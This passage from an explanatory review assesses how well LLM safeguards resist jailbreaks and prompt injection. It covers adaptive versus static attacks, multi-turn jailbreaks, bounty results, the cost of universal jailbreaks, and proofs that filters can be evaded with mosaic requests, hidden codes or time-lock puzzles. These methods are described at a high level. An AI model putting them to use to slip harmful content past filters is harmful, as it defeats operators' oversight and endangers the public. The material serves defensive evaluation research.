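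Critics could also object to the attackers' large budget. The researchers chose to test whether a defence can fail, not how much effort that takes. They compare filters with ciphers, which stay secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors offers no such protection. The large budget also mattered less than one might expect in the filter tests, where most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts and the typical success came much sooner.

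The small size of the filters is a more serious limitation. None of the four is known to resemble the fine-tuned language models that Anthropic uses, and a large filter might recognise disguised attacks that a small one misses. The paper argues that filters share the weaknesses of other neural networks, and that combinations of several filters failed too. This is a good reason to expect that larger filters can fail, but it doesn't show how often. In Anthropic's public demonstration, which was also a dynamic test, only four people got past every question. The two tests counted different things, but attackers' 90% success rate against small filters clearly can't be assumed to apply to Anthropic's system.

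Nasr and colleagues also left out one type of defence, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions cannot change the plan. In most of the chosen scenarios, an attack on such an agent was bound to fail. This design suits only some tasks, because an agent often has to read a message before knowing what to do about it. Still, the result for the 12 defences does not mean that every possible defence fails.

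The paper concludes that a test can never prove a defence robust. If testers fail to break the defence, the strength of the evidence that it is robust depends on how hard they tried.

### Smaller gaps in later studies

Three studies from 2026 found much smaller differences between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small open models. For each defence, it compared the most successful static attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive rate was only 11.5 percentage points higher.

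On Qwen3-4B, the average static rate covers 420 cases, while the average adaptive rate covers 40 that the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Static attacks would probably have done better on those 40 too, so the true effect of adaptation may be smaller than 20 points. With 40 cases, the margin of error on a single rate near 42% is about 15 points, and picking the highest of six such rates tends to overstate the result.

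Other features of the test, however, favoured the defences. The largest budget He and colleagues list is 260 queries per case, about a third of the limit in the 2025 study. All six attacks were general-purpose programs that learned from the defended system's responses, but nobody had designed them around the weaknesses of a particular defence.

The results for individual filters are clearer, because every adaptive attack used the same 40 cases. On Qwen3-4B, the six attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average with no defence, 27.9% with Prompt Guard and 33.8% with PIGuard. Neither filter gave much protection on average. Yet PIGuard had been the strongest of the four filters in the earlier study, though that study tested it with larger models.

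He et al. attribute such failures to the filters' reliance on whether a text resembles known injections. The attacker controls the text, so he can change the wording and keep the aim. Their defence, RETA, trains the model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. The six attacks succeeded against RETA in seven of 240 attempts (2.92%) on one model and nine of 240 (3.75%) on the other. The other defences in the same test did much worse. But the attacks were not designed for RETA's reasoning step, and in 2020 developers' own tests of this kind proved too weak for image classifiers.

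The paper also contains a warning about training on adaptive attacks. The researchers first trained a model on prompts from an automated attacker that was rewarded only for success. The attacker had settled on two kinds of prompt that worked and produced many variations of them. The model learned to resist those, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. When the researchers also rewarded the attacker for variety, training on its prompts protected the model better against unfamiliar attacks.

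*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) reported an even smaller gap. Its system has a language model rewrite untrusted text as plain statements of fact, which should remove any commands, and then labels each piece of text by how far the model should trust it. It does not block suspicious material. The system resisted 94% of static prompt injections and 87% of those from adaptive attackers. Without the system, the same model resisted 27% of the static injections.

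The drop of seven points could easily be chance. The adaptive figure comes from 30 scenarios, and its 95% interval runs from 70% to 95%, which includes the static result. The attacker also had a budget of ten per scenario. In the 2025 study, the typical successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no filter needed 13 attempts, so a limit of ten would have missed more than half of the successes. The two numbers may not measure exactly the same thing, but ten is very few either way.

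Shkolnikov gave some of his attackers detailed knowledge. One could practise on a reconstructed copy of the rewriting stage, but it did no better than an attacker that saw only the system's answers. Another could place coordinated instructions in several sources at once, and it failed in all 30 scenarios. An attacker with more options should do at least as well as one with fewer, because it can ignore the extra ones. When it does worse, the most likely explanation is that it had too few attempts to use them.

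The part of the system that decides which actions it may take does not depend on these results. It is ordinary program code, not the language model, and it ignores untrusted text when making these decisions. Shkolnikov checked this for every combination of inputs up to a certain size and proved that it also holds for longer chains. None of the 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded, but attackers could change what the system wrote, for example by getting a translation instead of a summary.

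### When adapted prompts do worse

The GuardrailAgent paper, from November 2026, reports a test in which adapted attacks succeeded less often than the originals. Chang and colleagues started with 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had a language model replace words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the known jailbreaks in the filter's store. The share of prompts that got through and produced a harmful answer fell from 4.9% to 1.4%.

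The rewording got 232 prompts past the filter's first check, which compares prompts with known jailbreaks. The second check, which looks for published attack methods, stopped all but 48. Only 20 of those worked on the chat model. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording had damaged the features that made the prompts effective.

The attack targeted one component and used feedback only from it, without information on whether the second check had caught a prompt or whether the chat model would still answer it. An attacker who adapted to the whole system would look for wording that passed every stage, as Carlini and Wagner did when they fooled a classifier and its detector together, and would also keep the original prompts that already worked. If the attacker could try both versions of each prompt, the success rate could not fall below 4.9%. The lower figure therefore measures the quality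 of the rewording and is not evidence that GuardrailAgent is safer against people who adapt.

In a separate test, Chang and colleagues tried to confuse the filter itself by adding five standard kinds of prompt injection to the jailbreaks. In the worst case, the detection rate fell from 93.1% to 85.9%, so the share of prompts that the filter missed doubled from 6.9% to 14.1%. The researchers consider this a success for the filter because it never reliably followed the injected instructions, and they think the additions mainly distorted the prompts. The misses still matter to an operator, whatever their cause, though some of the distorted prompts may no longer have worked. The additions were also fixed in advance, so this was a static test of a new kind of prompt.

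The four studies gave their attackers very different chances:

| Study | Static success rate | Adaptive success rate | Size of adaptive test | Limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, four filters with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–28% | 71–94% | 80 cases | 800 |
| He and colleagues, seven defences with Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | 40 cases | Up to 260 |
| Shkolnikov | 6% | 13% | 30 scenarios per attacker | 10 |
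| Chang and colleagues, rewording test | 4.9% | 1.4% | 1,440 prompts | 20 rewordings, without feedback from the whole system |

In the first three rows, the gap shrinks as the limit on attempts falls. The defences, models and tasks also differ, so we cannot conclude from three studies that the limit is the cause. But we would expect this pattern if the later tests were weaker, and the adaptive success rates are not a reliable ranking of the defences. Of the three later tests, only the one by He and colleagues comes close to the standard of the 2025 study. Shkolnikov's attackers had the necessary knowledge but too few attempts, and the rewording test lacked the feedback that an adaptive attacker would use.

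### Longer conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the technology company Cisco, is the largest recent comparison of single messages with longer conversations. It tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could reword a refused request, play a role, split up a task or escalate gradually. The table shows eight of the models, counting two settings of Grok separately, as Cisco does.

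| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

In the single-message test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 differed by about half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. In the multi-turn test, attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Cisco counted nearly five attacks per conversation, and these are probably not independent, but the gap is too large to be due to chance even if each conversation counts as a single trial.

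The three Amazon models did much better in the multi-turn test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. The two tests used different attacks, and Cisco had chosen many of the single prompts because they worked well on language models. Those prompts evidently exploited the Amazon models' weaknesses better than the multi-turn strategies did. The result does not show that longer conversations make these models safer, since an attacker can begin a conversation with any of the single prompts and so has at least as many ways to succeed as someone who sends one message. Because the attacks differed, the increases for other models do not measure the effect of extra turns alone. To isolate that effect, a tester would have to pursue the same goals in both tests and let the multi-turn attacker start with the single prompt.

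Attack success depended less on the strategy than on the model. Averaged over all the models, each of the five strategies succeeded 20% to 30% of the time, while within each strategy the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points. A model's settings could matter almost as much. Multi-turn attacks succeeded about half as often against Grok 4.1 Fast when reasoning was switched on, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers.

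These attacks were dynamic but not strictly adaptive, because the attacker responded to refusals but used the same families of strategy against every model instead of designing attacks for particular models. Cisco also tested the models without the content filters and special instructions of a finished product, so the figures describe the robustness of the models themselves. A filter that checks each message separately might miss a request spread over several turns, but this comparison did not test that. It also does not show how reliable the verdicts were, since Conley and Chang took them from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them.

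The report advises companies to demand multi-turn results from developers or commission their own tests before they adopt a model. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if buyers believe that published safety scores are incomplete. The Amazon results support that view less than a uniform rise would have, but Conley and Chang report them prominently.

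## Repeated attempts and the cost of a universal jailbreak

A blocking rate describes single attempts, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Attacks on Anthropic's 2025 classifiers succeeded 4.4% of the time in the automated test. With p = 4.4%, the formula gives a 59% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and 99% in 100. The table also includes two lower success rates.

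| Success rate per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.44% | 8% | 36% | 99% |
| 0.044% | 0.9% | 4% | 36% |

Cutting the success rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is much more work for someone typing by hand, but little more for someone whose program sends thousands of messages an hour, unless the operator spots the failures and closes the account.

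### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 techniques on the bookshop's assistant, once each, and 44 of them obtain the ending of a novel. Those 44 techniques might always work and the rest never, or every technique might work 4.4% of the time. The measured rate is the same in both cases, but retrying a failed technique can succeed only in the second.

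| | 44 techniques always work | Every technique works 4.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with one random technique, repeated 20 times | 4.4% | 59% |
| Chance of success with 20 different techniques | 60% | 59% |
| Average attempts to get one ending, changing technique each time | 22 | 23 |
| Average attempts to get the endings of ten novels | 31 | 227 |

In the first system, repeating a failed technique is useless. But an attacker who finds one that works can use it on every novel, so the other nine endings take one attempt each. In the second system, the attacker has to start again with each novel.

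The figure of 22 comes from a formula in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts. If k of M recorded attempts succeeded, the first success in a random order comes on average at position (M + 1)/(k + 1). The study cautions that such figures are meaningful only if the attempts differ. If an attacker sends identical text to a system that always gives the same answer, 100 attempts are equivalent to one. Some randomness has to come from the prompt, the model or the defence. The study recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00.

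Requests also differ in difficulty. If half the novels are impossible to get and attempts on the other half succeed 8.8% of the time, the average is still 4.4%. After 20 attempts per novel, the attacker will have about 42% of the endings, compared with the 59% that the formula predicts, and he will never have more than half. Anthropic's 4.4% is an average over many techniques and ten questions, so it doesn't imply that 100 attempts on one question would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

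### Forecasting from smaller tests

Researchers have measured how success grows with persistence. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that sends many random variations of a request and stops at the first success. If ASR is the share of requests that at least one of N attempts answers, the results across many models roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. A tester can fit the curve to a small number of attempts and extend it, and the study used this method to forecast its results from a tenth as many samples. Suppose ten attempts per request get answers to 20% of requests, and 100 attempts get answers to 50%. The table extends these invented figures and compares them with a calculation that treats all attempts as independent and all requests as equally hard.

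| Attempts per request | Power law | Independent attempts, equal requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 88% | Over 99.9% |

The power law rises more slowly because the easy requests fall first and leave the hard ones. If the n requests in a test have success rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the share still unanswered after N attempts is on average

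[(1 − p₁)ᴺ + (1 − p₂)ᴺ + … + (1 − pₙ)ᴺ] / n

Each term shrinks exponentially, but a sum of terms that shrink at very different rates can look like a power law for a long time. Once the terms for all but the hardest request are negligible, the sum falls exponentially too.

Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can be extended. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that attack success does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success rises faster after very many attempts, as if it had begun to follow a different law. The paper argues that the limited number of requests in the test sets could explain this apparent speedup. If so, a forecast for 10,000 attempts depends mostly on the hardest requests, which are the ones a small test gives the least information about. For example, a request that fails 100 times might have a success rate of one in 1,000 or one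 in a million.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* also names its own judge's false positives as one obstacle to checking the power law at larger numbers of attempts.

Developers also have to worry about rare failures in ordinary use. A model may seem safe in a small trial and then give dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query in a sample would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability grew predictably with sample size, so they could forecast it for a much larger sample.

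For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million will have a 1% chance. A tester who only counted dangerous answers would probably have seen none in the first 10,000 queries, and could only have used the rule of three to set an upper limit on their rate. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. Such forecasts assume that later queries come from the same kind of source, so they suit a growing number of users better than an attacker who searches for the one query that works.

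### Why developers measure effort

If attackers can make up for a low success rate with more attempts, a developer needs to know how much work a useful attack takes. Developers of filters against weapons information mostly ask this about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that someone without expertise needs a method that reliably obtains accurate answers, because they cannot check the answers themselves. They also need detailed help with nearly every step of a long process, which one lucky answer does not provide.

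In a model it calls illustrative, Anthropic treated a weapons project as a series of steps. It assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, because the best participant in its bounty programme had obtained fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The assumption of independence fails for a universal jailbreak, the case that matters most, because an attacker who gets past the filter at one step will probably get past it at the others.

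Researchers measure effort in hours, queries or money, and all three depend on the attacker. An expert needs fewer hours than a beginner, a program can send more queries than a person, and the cost varies with the attacker's tools and the model's prices. These measures cover only the effort of finding a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes it, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort or money until the developer fixes the flaw.

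### Red teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has run three large tests of this kind on its classifiers. For the prototype, it invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to find one technique that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from a model without safeguards.

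None of the 113 reports they submitted met this standard for all ten questions. One seemed to, but the participant had benefited from the software error that kept sending text after the classifier reacted. Anthropic made the task easier by describing the system's design to participants and, for most of the programme, telling them which answers had passed and letting them resubmit. But participants earned the full reward for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

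Anthropic summarises the participants' effort as over 3,000 hours, though its best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It based the estimate on usage logs, adjusted using the participants' own reports, which may have been too high. The prototype also blocked so much ordinary traffic that the result is weak evidence about a filter people could use every day.

The public challenge of February 2025 tested a more practical version. A jailbreak counted as universal if a single technique obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic decided which techniques qualified. A team of two found the only universal jailbreak. Another participant came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer himself and adapt the technique for some other questions. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to the four participants who got past every question.

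The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge, though the winning team needed far less time. Including the thousands of visitors who passed no question, the total is over 10,000 hours.

Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype and one in its replacement, but these numbers are too small to be more than weak evidence that the prototype was stronger. If people found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The prototype may well have been stronger, since it blocked so much.

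For the successor, Anthropic ran bounty programmes on four designs. As before, an answer counted only if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. A vulnerability was rated high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, universal | Time to find |
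|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design, rebuilt) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The results for the rebuilt 2025 design show why a rate per attempt can mislead. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.002%, but those who found universal jailbreaks reported an average of only 27 hours of work.

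Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Anthropic reports that the one high-risk vulnerability in this system took longer to find than the quickest find in any other design. But the quickest of 13 finds will usually take less time than a single find, even if the systems are equally strong. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low counts somewhat more impressive.

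Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is still compatible, by the rule of three, with people like the participants finding one every 580 hours on average. The bounty programme for the two-stage cascade also found no universal jailbreak, but expert red teamers outside the programme did find some. Anthropic reports this in a footnote and adds that the red teamers needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

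### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

The institute's staff attack AI systems before and after release, and some of their results include how long an expert worked on the attack. The most recent figure is from May 2026, when the newspaper The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the red team led by Xander Davies got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The article does not describe the attack as universal.

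In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, partly because users can switch off the filters.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute looked in each for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse that would produce forbidden information about as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards. Finding one took an expert ten minutes on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

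Much of that difference arose because the expert could break the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but needed a new technique for the later one. The comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it does not establish a trend for the industry. The six-hour result from 2026 also does not show that safeguards have become weaker, because it concerned hacking, and a newspaper's account of "getting past" safeguards may reflect a looser standard.

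The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much work developers put into them.

The institute's seven hours cannot be compared directly with the thousands of hours that Anthropic reports, because the institute timed a specialist who succeeded, while Anthropic added up the hours of hundreds of people, most of whom failed. Anthropic's most comparable figures are the 27 and 100 hours that successful participants reported, although they came from different people attacking different systems.

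### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures jailbreaking effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in June and July 2026 through the developers' public interfaces, so the results include the effect of any filters the developers run. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500 that seemed likely to work.

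The test had 360 harmful requests, split evenly among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers tried each combination on a small sample first and ran the full set only for those that did well.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
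|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. The costs in the table are for random search, so someone with the expert's experience would probably pay much less to run the attacks.

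*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result. It says the $58 attack on Grok obtained harmful information in every domain, but the criterion requires success in only one. In biology, none of the expert's 500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

The figure of $14,200 is a lower bound, and it depends on how much testing the researchers paid for as well as on the strength of the model. As a simplified example with invented prices, suppose that testing one combination costs $5. If 50 of 1,000 combinations work, an attacker will test 20 on average before finding one and pay $100. If none of the 1,000 works, the true share of working combinations is probably below 0.3%, so the attacker should expect to test at least 333 and pay at least $1,667. If the researchers had stopped after 100 failures, the bound for the same model would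 have been only $167.

The bound also allows for many undiscovered jailbreaks. If up to 0.3% of more than 100 million combinations could work, there may be 300,000 or more working combinations. The expert's 500 failures cannot narrow this down much, because he did not choose his combinations at random.

Mistakes by the automated judge could have hidden some successes. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, it had wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a technique that always worked might fail to qualify. The errors probably vary between techniques. They cannot explain the gap between the models, since the same judge identified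 hundreds of jailbreaks for two of them, but they do make a count of zero less conclusive.

The most important limitation is that all 1,500 attacks were static. Some included a second message, but its wording did not depend on the model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them at this scale would have cost too much, and they acknowledge that these can work especially well against the strongest systems. The $14,200 is thus a lower bound for an attacker who combines known techniques at random, not for a specialist with another method. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute needed for the better-defended system it tested would cost $1,400, although that was a different system.

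FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and says that finding no universal jailbreak for a model in this test does not certify it as secure. It plans to add new models as they appear. The models' failures are easier to interpret than their successes, because each of the hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is a technique an attacker could have used. These failures also matter to users of the stronger models, because an attacker can choose which system to target. If a poorly defended model would be equally useful to the attacker, the cost is $58, however much the others would cost to break.

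## Whether a blocked attack shows a robust model

Readers who take a high blocking rate as proof of a robust model rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The attacks in the test represent the attacks that people will make later.
2. The judge correctly decides which attacks succeeded.
3. Any harm is visible within a single exchange of one request and one answer.
4. The filter is present wherever people can use the model.

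They conclude that the system is robust, and from this that the model is robust too.

If all four premises hold, the system should stop about the same share of future attacks as it stopped in the test. Whether that share is high enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Even if the premises hold, the test result does not show that the model itself is robust, because a filter can stop every attack on a model that would have answered all of them.

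### Later attacks and missed successes

Nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks, because attackers will write them in response to the filter. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks around 12 published defences, their attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of them.

Even a new set of attacks may work better against some models than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given the origin of the prompts. Part of Astra's lead may therefore come from the prompts not having been written to defeat it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to test whether Astra resisted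 only the kinds of attack it had trained on.

Two prompt injection results show how much the source of the attacks can matter. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated indirect injections. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 attacks from its own competitions, and estimated the same chance at 8.5%. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would have expected a lower risk.

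The judge's mistakes matter less if they are random. The judge in FAR.AI's test missed 23.6% of real successes. If a judge missed that share at random and made no other mistakes, a reported success rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 1.3%.

Systematic mistakes can distort the results much more. If an attacker gets the model to disguise its answer well enough that the output filter does not detect it, a judge built on a similar language model may not detect it either. The test will then record the attack as a failure, so better disguises raise the filter's score. The UK AI Security Institute has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable such judges are, but testers also need people to check some of the "failed" attacks, especially those with odd-looking answers.

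### Harm spread over several requests

Suppose a detective novel has eight suspects, and a customer asks the bookshop's assistant whether seven of them have alibis, asking about each in a separate chat. Each question could come from a reader who has lost track of the plot, but together the seven truthful answers leave only the doctor as a suspect.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack a mosaic prompt. The user collects permitted answers in separate conversations and combines them into something the system would have refused to provide. An exchange classifier does not catch this attack, because each question is harmless even when read with its answer.

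The blocking rate does not reflect this failure, because a tester who labelled each request separately would mark all seven questions as harmless and all seven answers as correct. The filter could have a blocking rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero even though the customer learned the ending. To detect the problem, the tester would have to give an attacker a goal, allow several conversations, and check whether the attacker achieved it.

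Glukhov and colleagues considered the extreme case, a system that can return only two permitted answers. Even then, if the model follows a user's instructions for choosing between them, the user can extract any text one binary digit at a time. Three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight possibilities, and 20 can identify one of about a million. An output filter can prevent this only by limiting the system to a single answer, though an input filter might still catch the instructions.

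Mosaic attacks are also limited because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Any assistant will provide the letters of the alphabet, but these don't help someone who does not know what word to spell. Splitting up a request should therefore help someone who already understands most of a process more than it helps a beginner, who in Anthropic's view needs detailed help with nearly every step. Glukhov and colleagues add that users may sometimes get the overall structure from the model as well, and that the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

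Developers can look beyond a single exchange. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can typically be seen only across several messages. It also has a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. But a user could still divide the requests among several accounts or competing companies' assistants, so that no single operator would see them all.

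### What theory rules out

Better training can improve a classifier, but some limits would remain. Researchers have proved several of them mathematically, each under particular assumptions.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, for image classifiers, detecting that an input has been tampered with is almost as hard as labeling it correctly despite the tampering. He measured tampering by the distance between the original image and the altered one. A detector is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that labels every image correctly up to a distance of ε/2, without rejecting any.

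The proof is short. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε/2, which produces the image x′. The new classifier first runs the detector on x′ and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is in that range. Any image the classifier finds is at most

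ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

from x, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image with the wrong label. The label must therefore be correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, which is why a code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. The search would take far too long for practical use, but the theorem lets researchers check whether a claim is plausible. Suppose a developer reports a detector that is 90% robust on a standard set of small images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. That implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of up to 4, at a time when the best known classifier reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Researchers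 retested many of these detectors and broke them completely.

The theorem gives a reason to doubt that recognising attacks is necessarily much easier than resisting them, but it does not apply directly to runtime filters. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts, and an attacker can rewrite a request completely instead of changing it slightly.

Output filters can also miss disguised answers. If the customer and the assistant agree that "We have it in paperback" means that the doctor did it, the filter has only an ordinary sentence about a book to check. Glukhov and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the model can apply any reversible code to its answers and the filter has no information about which code the user has chosen, any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one. A filter that had to block every forbidden meaning would therefore have to block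 everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply the code without mistakes and that the filter sees only the output. It does not cover a filter that also checks the user's message, such as Anthropic's input classifier, which learned to block attempts to set up a code. Glukhov and colleagues also left out filters that use a model's internal activations.

For requests that involve computer code, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is of a permitted kind. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not apply to real computers. The researchers cite the long history of malware that evades detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

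A filter is also limited by having less computing power than the model it protects. Anthropic's 2026 filters, for example, add only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its main proof on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that take little time to create but a fixed, larger amount of computation to open. A model with enough time can open the puzzle and follow the instructions inside, but a filter that runs much faster can neither open it nor tell that the prompt contains instructions.

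Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which every filter much faster than the model fails. They assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter cannot use the model's internals. They consider the difference in speed realistic because a developer with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model, and would then have to make the filter safe.

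A second proof concerns output filters, including ones that use more computation than the model. In this case, neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the standard for which answers are harmful. A third proof covers models that secretly cooperate with an attacker through a shared key.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that filters fail for some specially constructed models. They concede that the behaviour of these models may be contrived, but note that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum network in 2016. Their main theorem also does not cover probes, which read the model's activations, though this does not mean that probes are secure.

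Under their assumptions, these proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible input, but they don't give the miss rate of any particular filter. A filter could stop every attack anyone ever tries on it, even if some inputs would defeat it. Only tests can show how often a given filter fails against a given group of attackers.

### What the system's score says about the model

An attack on a filtered system succeeds only if the model gives in and the filter misses it:

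system's success rate = share of attacks that the model gives in to × share of those that the filter misses

A tester who measures only the left-hand side cannot work out the two numbers on the right. Suppose one shop's assistant has a model that complies with 20% of attacks and a filter that misses 5%. Another shop's assistant has a model that complies with every attack and a filter that misses 1%.

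| | Strict model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives in | 20% | 100% |
| Filter misses | 5% | 1% |
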